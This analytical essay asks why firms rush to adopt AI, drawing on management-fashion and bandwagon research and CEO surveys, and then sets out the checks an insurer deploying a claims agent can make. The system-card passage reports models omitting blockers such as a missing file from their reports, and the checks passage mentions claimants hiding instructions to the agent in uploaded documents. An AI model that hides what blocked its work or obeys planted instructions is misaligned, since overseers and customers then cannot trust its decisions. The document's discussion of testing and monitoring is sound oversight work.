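Executives know that consultancies profit when firms buy AI, so sales talk alone should not be enough to hurry them. Since the early 1990s, management researchers have studied why firms adopt ideas that may not benefit them. One reason they give is that an idea can help a manager even when it does little for the firm.

### How an idea becomes fashionable

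Most early research on how new practices spread assumed that the practices benefited the organisations that adopted them. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, pointed out that this assumption makes it hard to ask when inefficient practices spread, or when organisations reject efficient ones.

Abrahamson set out a fuller theory in *Management Fashion* (1996). Shareholders, employees and others expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep improving them. It is often unclear which methods are efficient, so managers adopt those that people believe to be efficient and new. Nothing stays new for long, so managers need a steady supply of new methods. This comes from consultancies, management gurus, the business press and business schools, which Abrahamson calls "fashion setters". A management fashion is a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread by these fashion setters,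 that a technique is at the forefront of progress. An IT fashion is the same kind of belief about an information technology.

Fashion setters invent or rediscover management techniques, pick those they think managers will want, and publicise a case for them. They have to persuade managers that a serious problem exists and that the technique is the best way to solve it. Abrahamson writes that some try to frighten managers with "threats of managerial demise" if they ignore the problem, and tempt them with stardom if they act. The warning that late adopters of AI will never catch up closely fits this description.

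Abrahamson's main example is quality circles, groups of workers who meet to discuss how to improve a product. Promoters argued that Japanese firms had used them and prospered, so American firms should too. By one estimate, 90% of the Fortune 500 adopted them between 1980 and 1982. A later survey found that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 adopters had dropped them by 1987.

Abrahamson does not think managers are gullible. Fashion setters, such as consultancies, have to work out what managers already want, and they lose standing if they seem behind the times. A consultancy that advised every client to wait might therefore lose both its fees and its reputation for being ahead.

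### Copying other firms

When a technology is hard to judge, a firm can save effort by copying other firms, which may know something it doesn't. But if those firms were also copying, their choices are very weak evidence that the technology is worth adopting.

In *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons* (1993), Abrahamson and Rosenkopf modelled two pressures that grow as more organisations adopt an innovation. Managers may fear that their firm will look odd without it, or that the firm will perform worse than average if the adopters turn out to profit. In simulations, these pressures could lead most organisations to adopt an innovation that most of them expected to lose money on. Small differences between groups of organisations also had large effects on how far adoption spread.

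An example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Ten firms are considering a new system. The first expects to gain $50,000 from it, the second to lose $50,000, the third to lose $150,000, and so on down to the tenth, which expects to lose $850,000. Each firm that adopts makes staying out feel $100,000 worse for the rest. The first firm adopts because it expects a profit. Staying out now feels $100,000 worse to the second firm, which is more than the $50,000 it expects to lose by adopting, so it adopts too. For the third, staying out feels $200,000 worse, which is more than its expected loss of $150,000. Eventually all ten adopt, although nine expect to lose money. If the third firm had expected to lose $250,000, it would have stayed out, and so would the seven after it.

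Adopting makes sense for the nine firms if customers really do leave firms that lack the system, because the $100,000 is then a real cost. If the only pressure is embarrassment, they are wasting money. In the models of *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences*, a follow-up paper, bandwagons formed even when firms heard about other adopters' losses. The researchers expect bandwagons especially where gains are hard to measure, as they have been with AI so far.

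A manager can also have good personal reasons to follow competitors into a purchase that is bad for the firm. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of earning the firm $10 million and a 60% chance of losing it $10 million. The firm should not buy, because it would lose $2 million on average. But most of its competitors have bought the system. If the chief executive buys it and it fails, it will probably have failed at those competitors too, and the chance that the board fires the chief executive is perhaps 5%. If the chief executive refuses and the system works, the firm will be one of the few that missed out, and the chance of dismissal is perhaps 50%. Buying therefore carries a 3% risk of dismissal (60% × 5%), while refusing carries a 20% risk (40% × 50%).

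### Who gained from fashionable technology

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, found that companies associated with popular management techniques such as teamwork and total quality management did not perform better financially. But people admired them more and thought they were more innovative and better managed, and their chief executives earned more.

*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) followed 109 companies drawn from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All of them had appeared in Fortune's ranking of admired companies and had reported their planned spending on eight technologies or technology-based practices, including ERP, e-commerce and data warehouses. Wang separately measured how often the press mentioned each company alongside a technology that was becoming more popular, and how much the company invested.

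| | Reputation, next year | Chief executive's salary and bonus, next year | Company's financial performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | 0.52% higher | 0.27% higher | No difference |
| $1 million more invested in fashionable technology | 0.66 points higher on a 10-point scale | About $45,000 higher | Lower the next year, higher by the third |

Companies gained reputation from press mentions even when they had not invested in the technology. The gain in pay from investing did not depend on company performance, measured as the sum of returns on assets, equity and sales. The last cell compares companies that invested more than their peers with those that invested less.

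The direction of the estimates in the table is more reliable than their size. If each $1 million really added 0.66 points, $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the reputation scale to the top. Admired companies also attract press coverage and tend to remain admired. Measuring reputation a year later reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

Still, the chief executive benefits within a year, while the company does worse at first and benefits only by the third year. A chief executive who expects to leave in two years has good reason to invest in whatever is fashionable, whether or not the company will eventually gain. A better reputation may help the company too, for example by making it easier to hire or raise money, but press mentions alone did not improve its results.

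Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage had peaked did not improve their reputations by doing so. Managers who want credit for adopting it therefore face a deadline, even if their firms could wait without losing anything. Wang did not compare early with late investors, so the study can't show whether a company that invested three years later would have had the same performance gain.

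The study also gives some support to firms that invest in what is fashionable. Unlike quality circles, most of the eight technologies became an ordinary part of how the companies worked. The loss followed by a gain also resembles the J-curve.

### Why the warnings sound true

Many people already believe that going first is an advantage. Bolton's *Believing in First Mover Advantage* used six studies at the Wharton School to investigate why. The studies were about companies that launch products, not firms that buy technology.

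One part of the work compared the press with academic journals from 1985 to 2002. Among articles that mentioned first movers, 61% of those in leading business publications also used the word "advantage", compared with 25% and 31% in two academic databases. In a survey of 4,819 managers, those who read more business magazines believed more strongly in first-mover advantage. The magazines may have strengthened that belief, or managers who already held it may read more business magazines.

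In one experiment, 94 students read about curling, in which two teams take turns sliding stones towards a target. One group read that the early stones decide the game, another that the later stones do, and a third only that the captain chooses the strategy. The first group thought teams playing first would win about 58 rounds in 100, and the second group thought 38. The students then read about two firms that planned to launch the same new product, one in the middle of the following year and the other at the end. Students taught nothing about playing order favoured the earlier firm as much as those taught that the early stones decide the game. Even those taught that the later stones matter more favoured it, though slightly less.

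Bolton also tested 85 members of the American Marketing Association. One group listed examples in which going first had been an advantage, a second listed examples in which it had been a disadvantage, a third could list both, and a fourth listed none. All then chose whether to invest in a firm launching a product in six months or one launching in a year. In the disadvantage group, 53% chose the earlier firm, compared with 81% of the other participants. However, the groups' ratings of how successful each firm would be did not differ measurably, and each group had only about 20 people.

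These experiments show that the belief is hard to shift, but not that it is wrong. Participants knew almost nothing about the two firms except their launch dates, and earlier entrants do tend to have larger market shares. Applying the belief to a firm that is buying software its rivals can also buy would be a mistake, but Bolton did not test whether managers do this. If they do, asking them for examples of early buyers who lost money might help before a large purchase. This would take little effort, though the evidence for it is one small experiment.

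### What chief executives say about AI

The most quoted evidence that firms buy AI out of fear comes from IBM (2025), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. Of these, 64% acknowledged that "the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies" before they clearly understand their value.

The statement refers to "some technologies", not AI in particular, and does not specify how much money is involved. The technology site Tech.co nonetheless ran the story under the headline *Most AI Spending Due to Fear of Falling Behind, According to IBM* (Mousicos, 2025). If the 64% who agreed each spent 5% of their technology budget this way, and all the budgets were the same size, fear would account for 3.2% of spending. In the same survey, only 37% said it was better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

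Other answers suggest that haste caused problems. Half of the chief executives said the pace of recent investment had left their organisation with disconnected, piecemeal technology. The chief executives also reported that only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return.

In BCG's January 2026 survey, 72% of chief executives said they were the main decision maker on AI, twice the share a year earlier. Half agreed that their job stability depended on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026. If they are right, the person with the most to lose personally now makes many of the AI decisions. But getting AI right does not have to mean moving fast, and a chief executive who expected to lose the job over an expensive failure would also have agreed.

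BCG also asked which of several statements best described how chief executives felt about investing in AI.

| | Confident that AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
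| India | 76% | 3% |

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. IBM's *Indian CEOs Double Down on AI Investments to Drive Long Term Innovation* reports that 69% of Indian chief executives agreed with its statement about falling behind, but only 3% of the Indian chief executives in BCG's survey chose pressure as their main feeling. An executive can agree that fear drives some investments and still be mainly confident. BCG's figures for single countries also come from small samples, since its 640 chief executives were spread over 16 markets.

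IBM and BCG both sell AI services, so they have a reason to make the fear of being left behind look widespread. In the foreword to IBM's results, its vice chairman, Gary Cohn, wrote that leaders not using AI and their own data were "making a conscious business decision not to compete". But chief executives may understate their fear because they want to sound confident. The surveys are reasonable evidence that some chief executives feel rushed, but not of how many do or how much they spend as a result.

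### Do consultants cause the hurry?

Firms might have hurried to deploy AI even without warnings from consultancies and AI sellers. In Abrahamson's theory, managers also follow fashions because real technical and economic changes have left their firms performing worse than they could, and they want to learn how to respond.

The possible causes would leave different traces:

| Cause of the hurry | Where adoption should speed up most |
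|---|---|
| Consultants | Among firms that hired a consultancy, compared with similar firms that did not |
| Competitors | Among firms whose close rivals have just adopted for unrelated reasons |
| Investors | Among listed companies, compared with similar private ones |
| Vendors | Among firms whose existing software supplier has just begun to sell AI |
| Technical progress | In work that a new model can suddenly do, soon after its release |

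To learn whether consultancies' advice leads firms to adopt AI, researchers would need a case where some firms received that advice by chance. Comparing clients with other firms would not be enough, because firms that already want AI are more likely to hire a consultant.

The evidence that such warnings persuade managers is thin so far. In an earlier paper, Wang argued that the more popular an idea becomes in discussions of information technology, the more firms adopt the technology behind it. Abrahamson cites a study in which hospitals were more likely to adopt a form of organisation if the press had covered it more. But the press also writes more about things that work. *Mimicry Market* (2012), a study of Dutch accounting firms from 1925 to 1990, argues that consultants pass on real news about which kinds of firm are growing and surviving. If so, advice and real success would rise together,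 making it difficult to say which persuaded managers.

There is better evidence that firms influence each other. A review called *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) describes a 2024 study that analysed the text of more than 1.1 million German, Austrian and Swiss company websites from 2019 to 2021. It found that AI spread somewhat like an epidemic between nearby or connected firms. Neighbouring firms may have frightened each other into adopting AI, but they may also have exchanged useful advice or hired the same specialists.

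The case that investors pressure firms to adopt AI rests mostly on argument rather than data. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), which contains no measurements, argues that investors and business partners increasingly expect firms to show that they use AI, so some firms claim to use it while doing little with it. If that is right, studies that count mentions of AI in annual reports overstate adoption.

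In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a financial firm simulated by an AI model drops its caution and buys AI because "we're falling behind competitors if we wait longer". The model may have learned that reasoning from the business press, so the simulation is weak evidence of what real firms do.

The timing of adoption suggests that technical progress matters a lot. The McKinsey Global Institute was already writing of an "insurmountable advantage" in 2018, yet *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* puts adoption among these companies at only 5% in 2022. Adoption then more than quadrupled by 2025, after ChatGPT appeared. A much better product can explain that sudden jump in a way that a years-old warning can't. However, consultants also became more insistent after 2022, and much of the growth was in technology companies, many of which sell AI.

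BCG's country figures are a small piece of evidence against both explanations. The large consultancies and AI vendors work in both Britain and India, and the technology is much the same in each, yet British chief executives were about nine times as likely as Indian ones to say they mainly felt pressure. Local factors, such as investors, the press or how people tend to answer surveys, must explain at least part of the difference.

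The most likely explanation is that better AI made firms interested, and that competitors, investors and advisers then affected how urgent adoption felt. None of these studies isolates the effect of consultants.

### The view that firms are too slow

Some people think firms should hurry more. Ryan McManus, who heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, argues in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that companies slow to grasp AI will fall behind competitors that won't wait. He blames the slow pace on caution, self-protection, and a shortage of people who understand the technology. McManus advises boards on AI for a living, so he too has an interest in the matter.

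65% of directors of public companies rank AI as the top issue on their board's agenda, but only 22% of S&P 500 companies disclose that their board oversees AI, and only 29% of leaders say their board has the right expertise. By these figures, boards are unprepared, which could be a reason to learn faster but also to deploy more slowly.

Bandwagon theory offers a stronger argument for his view, because fear of looking different can also hold firms back when few others have adopted. In the example of the ten firms, if the first had expected a loss of $50,000 instead of a gain, nobody would have adopted, even if the system would have made all ten money. Staw and Epstein mention other researchers who think the main problem in management is that firms know what works and fail to do it. The American banks that waited until the late 1970s to install cash machines were probably too slow.

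Some of the delay in adopting AI was reasonable, though. Yu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of computer vision, which found that most possible uses were not worth the cost if firms had to build the models themselves. Firms that waited until they could rent a model may have saved money.

McManus also warns against moving too fast, citing Ford, which installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. A Ford vice president admitted that the company had mistakenly thought AI and its design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. Ford rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and mentor younger staff, and later returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings.

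## What should a firm check before it deploys AI built by someone else?

Ford learned only after trying to replace its experienced engineers that its AI inspection systems still needed them. Firms can avoid many such surprises. Most firms that use AI are deployers, meaning they use a system built by another company, the developer. Safety diligence is the set of checks a deployer makes, before and after it starts using the system, to find and limit the harm the system could do.

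### Why the developer's own tests don't settle the matter

Large developers test their models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Before offering GPT-6 Astra to customers in September 2026, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model.

A software company could take some comfort from that result, but an insurer that wants the model to handle claims learns much less from it. The insurer would give the model different data, such as repair bills and photographs of dented cars, and might let it send payments. The model would also deal with claimants, some of them upset and a few of them dishonest, rather than OpenAI's engineers. Any of these differences could lead to errors that never appeared in the coding tasks. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra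 System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which reports that two newer models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra, in two of OpenAI's tests, to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A programmer might soon notice such an omission in a coding project. But if an insurer's claims agent could not open a doctor's letter, refused the claim anyway and did not mention the letter, the decision would look complete. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. An insurer that builds a claims agent on one of these models would probably have to write and test its own instructions.

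Developers' tests are still useful, because few insurers could work out for themselves whether a model would help someone attack a computer network. But an insurer knows its own claims better than any developer does.

### The checks, in order

Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to handle its 50,000 claims a year. The agent would read each claim, decide whether to pay and write to the customer.

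1. Define the use and the worst outcome. The insurer decides which claims the agent may handle and what counts as a serious error, such as refusing a valid claim or sending one customer's medical records to another. Paying $40 too much for a windscreen would not count. It should decide this before testing, because a team that is keen to go live will be tempted to call an awkward error minor.
2. Read the developer's documentation. It should cover the intended uses, the known weaknesses and the situations in which nobody should use the system. Developers revise these documents, as OpenAI did within a week, so someone has to keep reading them.
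3. Test on the firm's own cases. Experienced staff check the agent's decisions on real claims, including some difficult ones. To look for the omission that OpenAI found, they could remove the doctor's letter from 50 injury claims and count how often the agent reports that it is missing.
4. Limit data access and permissions. The agent needs the file for the claim it is handling, not the whole customer database. It might approve payments of up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a person. These limits still help when the tests have missed something, such as a claimant who hides instructions to the agent in an uploaded document.
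5. Assign a person who can stop the system. That person must understand the agent, see the complaints and be able to switch it off without asking a manager whose savings target depends on it.
6. Roll out in stages. At first the agent works on live claims while staff still make every decision. Then it handles small, simple claims alone. The insurer should move to the next stage when the results are good enough, not just when the planned date arrives.
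7. Monitor. Staff recheck a random sample of decisions every week and track complaints and overturned refusals. OpenAI runs its own monitoring for misaligned behaviour when outside customers use Astra with tools, but that would probably not catch an honest mistake about what a policy covers. When the developer updates the model, the insurer should repeat its tests, because the old results describe a system it no longer uses.
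8. Plan the reversal. The insurer keeps enough trained staff to take the work back, and it records which decisions the agent made so that it can reopen them.
9. Settle liability in the contract. The contract should cover who pays for a wrong decision, how much notice the developer gives before it changes the model, and whether the insurer can retrieve its records if it leaves. The earlier checks show what the contract needs to cover, so the insurer may want a short trial agreement first and the full one later.

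### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the insurer tests the agent on 300 randomly chosen claims and staff find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a 1% rate and 300 cases. So, at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 1%. At 50,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 500 serious errors.

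The table extends this to larger tests, assuming that a claim takes 20 minutes to check and that five claims handlers each spend 35 hours a week on checking.

| Clean cases | Highest rate the test leaves open | Serious errors a year at that rate | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 2 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 6 weeks |

The highest rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean cases. The agent's true rate may be far lower, but an agent that would make 250 serious errors a year has a 22% chance of passing the 300-case test without one. If staff find one serious error in 3,000 cases, the highest rate rises to about 0.16%, and the insurer needs roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no further serious errors, to bring it back to 0.1%.

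Random samples also contain few of the rare claims that may matter most. If 2% of claims involve serious injuries, a sample of 300 will include about six. Even if the AI handles all six correctly, its error rate on that kind of claim could still be as high as 39%. The insurer should test these claims separately or leave them to people.

A target of 0.1% may also be too strict. Staff make serious errors too, and if they get 1.5% of claims badly wrong, an agent that gets 1% badly wrong is an improvement. Delaying it for months would then leave customers worse off. The insurer can estimate the staff's error rate by having a second person check their decisions on the same claims.

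Expanding the test from 300 cases to 3,000 takes about five more weeks. If the agent saves $10 a claim, the delay costs the insurer about $50,000, and 900 hours of checking at $50 an hour cost another $45,000. If a serious error costs $2,000 to fix, the $95,000 total would cover about 48 of them. An agent that makes serious errors on 1% of claims would make about that many in five weeks. The larger test would cost more than it saved if the agent rarely made serious errors, but the insurer can't know that without testing.

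A hurried firm would probably cut the steps that take the longest. It would probably still define the use and read the documents, since that takes days and it has to sign a contract anyway. Testing takes weeks, and a staged rollout can take much longer. If the agent starts with a tenth of the claims, about 100 a week, it will need 30 weeks to reach 3,000. The reversal plan is also easy to drop, because nobody notices it is missing until something goes wrong. This is a prediction, not evidence of how many firms skip each step.

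A firm that is short of time can limit what the agent does rather than skip checks. If the insurer gives the agent only 5,000 simple claims a year and draws its 300 test cases from those, the ceiling falls from 500 serious errors a year to 50.

### What the law requires of deployers

In December 2026 most of the AI rules written for deployers had not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Starts |
|---|---|
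| EU AI Act: support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Colorado: automated decisions about people | 1 January 2027 |
| California: automated decisions about people | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26: listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26: AI in regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2028 |

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of these systems must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, tell workers before using it in the workplace, and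 tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also softened the one general duty already in force. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

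The regulation also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption depends on when the developer first sold that model of the system, so a later buyer of the same unchanged system gets the same exemption. A firm therefore gains nothing under this rule by buying early.

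The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The list probably doesn't cover an agent that settles car insurance claims, but it could cover the same insurer's recruitment software.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers insurance claims, as well as areas that include jobs, housing, lending and health care. It replaced a broader 2024 act that never took effect. The law applies when an automated system materially influences an important decision about someone. The deployer must give notice that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, it must explain in plain language what role the system played. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by someone who has the training and authority to overturn the decision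 and does not simply defer to the system. Deployers must keep records for three years.

Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data count as complying with the new act in their insurance business, but not in their hiring. In discrimination cases, the act requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, and it generally voids contract clauses that make one side pay for the other's own discrimination. A developer that has given the required documentation is not liable under these provisions for a use it did not intend, market or agree to, so a deployer has good reason to read that documentation.

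Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 firms usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay the act's start. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this offer would not bind the office later.

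California's rules are narrower in most respects, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They apply mainly to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data, and only when a system makes a decision without real human involvement. Their list of covered decisions does not include insurance. Where the rules apply, the business must give detailed notice beforehand and generally let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

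Neither Article 26 nor the Colorado act requires deployers to test a system on their own cases before deploying it, so an insurer could comply with both and still skip the check that takes the most work. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois don't require this test either, because they apply to developers of the most advanced models. Those developers' duties include publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents, which may give deployers more documents to review.

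Two voluntary standards go further. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a guide to finding, measuring and managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Neither sets an acceptable error rate or a number of test cases, so the insurer would still have to choose both.

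## Do firms that hurry skip those checks?

The argument that hurry makes AI deployment less safe assumes that hurry leads firms to check less and that the skipped checks would have prevented harm. If either assumption is false, warnings about being left behind may waste firms' money without making anyone less safe.

There is good evidence that many deployers skip checks, but much less that hurry is the reason. Some managers and programmers say pressure for speed led them to approve or release things they had doubts about, but none of the surveys compares hurried firms with unhurried ones. The best evidence on whether skipping checks leads to harm concerns only one check, controlling who can use an AI system and its data. Firms without that control report far more security incidents involving AI, though the way the researchers asked may explain some of the difference.

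### How many deployers make the checks

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, which the Australian government sponsored, surveyed 418 organisations that were using or installing AI. Only 21% had assessed a vendor's performance claims when planning to use an AI system they could not fully inspect. This was the least common of the 45 practices in the survey, and only half of the highest-scoring organisations had done it. The question assumed that the organisation was planning to use such a system, so some of the other 79% may have had no such claims to assess.

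Three other surveys cover different checks. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) contains official statistics from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) summarises a study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out for IBM. The study covered 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) examines its results in detail. Insurance Business' *Widening ‘AI proof gap’ exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton.

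| Check | Share that had it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, rigorous testing | 34% | Australian organisations (Fifth Quadrant) |
| A way for people to intervene in AI decisions | 37% | Australian organisations (Fifth Quadrant) |
| Strict approval before deployment | 38% | Organisations that had a data breach (ComplexDiscovery) |
| Access controls on AI models and data | 40% | Organisations that had a data breach (ComplexDiscovery) |
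| Security practices for AI | 24% | UK businesses using, adopting or considering AI (DSIT) |
| A tested plan for responding to AI failures | 20% | Organisations surveyed by Grant Thornton (Insurance Business) |

These figures are rough. The British group includes businesses that were only considering AI and had little reason to have security practices for it yet. Every organisation in the IBM study had already suffered a breach, and IBM sells products that would fix many of the gaps it reports. But the Australian and British governments, which do not sell AI security, report figures that are just as low.

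Some survey sponsors use wording that almost guarantees an alarming result. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reports that 89% of organisations lacked "comprehensive" testing of their AI systems. The figure comes from a survey of more than 300 security leaders by HackerOne, which sells security testing. A firm could test its claims agent on 3,000 cases and still not call its testing comprehensive.

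Estimates of how many firms have AI policies vary widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using a survey it ran with McKinsey, reports that the share of organisations with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. In the IBM study, 68% of organisations had no AI governance policy. IBM's figure combines the 35% with no policy and the 33% still writing one, and including the second group accounts for just over half of the difference. The respondents also differed. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) says that its respondents were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, and firms that employ such people are more likely to have a policy.

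Having a policy is also much easier than carrying out its checks. Nearly 250 Australian organisations later assessed themselves with an online version of the index, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*. While 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance, only 20% had robust processes for detecting problems once a system was live, and 17% had oversight suited to AI that acts autonomously.

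It is unclear whether these checks are becoming less common. Among the breached organisations, the share with strict approval processes fell from 45% to 38% in a year, and the share that regularly looked for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. The share that attacked their own AI systems to find weaknesses rose from 22% to 25%. The Ponemon Institute studies different organisations every year, so changes of this size may reflect who took part.

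### Is time pressure the reason?

IBM said in 2025 that firms were skipping security "in favor of do-it-now AI adoption", as quoted in American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach*. IBM's data showed that controls were missing, but that could also be because firms did not know how to install them. To link the gaps to hurry, a survey has to ask firms about pressure to move quickly.

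In Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision makers said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven called those concerns "extreme" but said that the need to keep pace with competitors and internal demand had overridden them. This is the most direct evidence that competitive pressure affects decisions about AI. It doesn't show how many checks firms skipped, since a manager can feel pressured and still insist on a test, or approve a system after the firm has fixed the problem. Trend Micro also benefits if firms worry about this, because it sells AI security.

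According to EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 85% of 500 US technology executives polled said their organisation put speed to market first and managed risks as the technology developed. The other 15% prioritised "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment". The result is hard to interpret because few firms would claim exhaustive vetting, and a firm with sensible testing and a staged rollout could honestly choose the first answer. The executives worked at technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, many of which build AI as well as deploying it.

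The clearest admissions come from software development, where it is easy to say whether someone tested the code. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI generated code* (2026) describes a survey by Tricentis, which sells software testing. In it, 60% of organisations shipped untested code, and 32% said they did so knowingly, mainly because leaders put speed ahead of quality. Three in ten blamed the volume of code AI produces. But the share that shipped untested code was 63% the year before, and it should have risen if pressure to adopt AI were causing many more firms to skip tests.

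In a separate survey of 241 people who use AI coding tools, 30% said they did not have enough time to review AI-generated code thoroughly, and 51% had found security flaws in AI-assisted code after release (IT Security Guru, 2026). These figures would support both links in the argument if the people short of time had found more flaws than the others, but the totals don't show whether they did. Teams that look harder for flaws will also find more of them.

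Another survey, which DIGIT covered, found that 81% of organisations knowingly ship vulnerable code. This is not always careless, since a firm may release a program with a minor flaw because the flaw is hard to exploit and customers need the other fixes in that version.

Stanford HAI and McKinsey surveyed organisations about what stopped them from putting responsible AI measures in place, but did not offer lack of time as an answer.

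| Obstacle | Share naming it, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge and training | 59% |
| Limited resources or budget | 48% |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 38% |
| Resistance within the organisation | 26% |
| Lack of support from executives | 14% |

Almost no respondents chose "other", so the survey is unlikely to have entirely missed lack of time as an important obstacle, although some people who were short of time may have chosen "resources". In the same survey, only 16% said that responsible AI policies had slowed product launches, and 19% said the policies had sped them up. A policy alone may take little time, though, and these answers do not show how long testing takes.

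Hurry might also reduce checking by making questions unwelcome. In Ludicity's *AI Mania Is Eviscerating Global Decision-Making* (2026), a consultant describes companies with more than 500 employees where people risk their careers if they doubt that AI is the answer, and says project leaders often avoid measuring even whether anyone uses their AI tools. Such a firm could skip monitoring even with a generous schedule. This is one person's experience, written to persuade, and it comes from firms that had hired a consultant. But the fear it describes would be hard to measure with surveys, because employees who are afraid to raise doubts may not admit it in a questionnaire either.

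The nearest evidence comes from the interviews with companies that installed ERP systems, where managers who ran short of time cut testing and training. AI deployments probably work in a similar way, but so far this is an inference from an older technology. For a firmer answer, researchers could compare the hours spent on testing in AI projects that had a fixed launch date with the hours in similar projects at the same firm that did not.

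### Does less checking cause harm?

In the IBM study, 21% of the breached organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% the year before. Of those that had such an incident, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Across all the organisations, only 40% had access controls on their AI models and data. Combining these figures gives an estimate of how often incidents happened with and without controls.

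| Per 100 breached organisations | Number | AI incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 60 | 19.3 | 32% |
| With access controls | 40 | 1.7 | 4% |

On this estimate, organisations without access controls were more than seven times as likely to have an AI incident. It makes sense that a system anyone can get into is easier to attack. If the missing controls caused the whole difference, and hurry led ten more organisations in every hundred to go without them, about three more in that hundred would have an AI incident.

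The real effect is probably smaller. An organisation that has suffered an attack on its AI system is more likely to conclude that its controls were not "proper". The 92% and the 40% may also come from questions with slightly different definitions. Well-run organisations tend to have many other protections besides access controls, and these may explain some of the difference. As ComplexDiscovery points out, the study does not establish causation, and its sample is not statistically representative.

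The most common causes of these incidents were badly configured cloud systems and weaknesses in connected software, each at 27%. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that incident rates were similar for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors. Both findings suggest that what a deployer does with a system matters more than where the system came from. They also mean that an AI incident can result from a configuration mistake, which is how Capital One lost its customers' data.

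Evidence for the other checks is weaker, partly because surveys define harm so differently. EY (2025) surveyed 975 senior executives, and 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, with 64% losing more than $1 million. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. That survey counted only injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights or the law, and harm to property, communities or the environment, while EY's broader definition could include the cost of a project that did not comply with a regulation. EY's figure also cannot show whether checks help, because too few firms reported no losses to allow a comparison.

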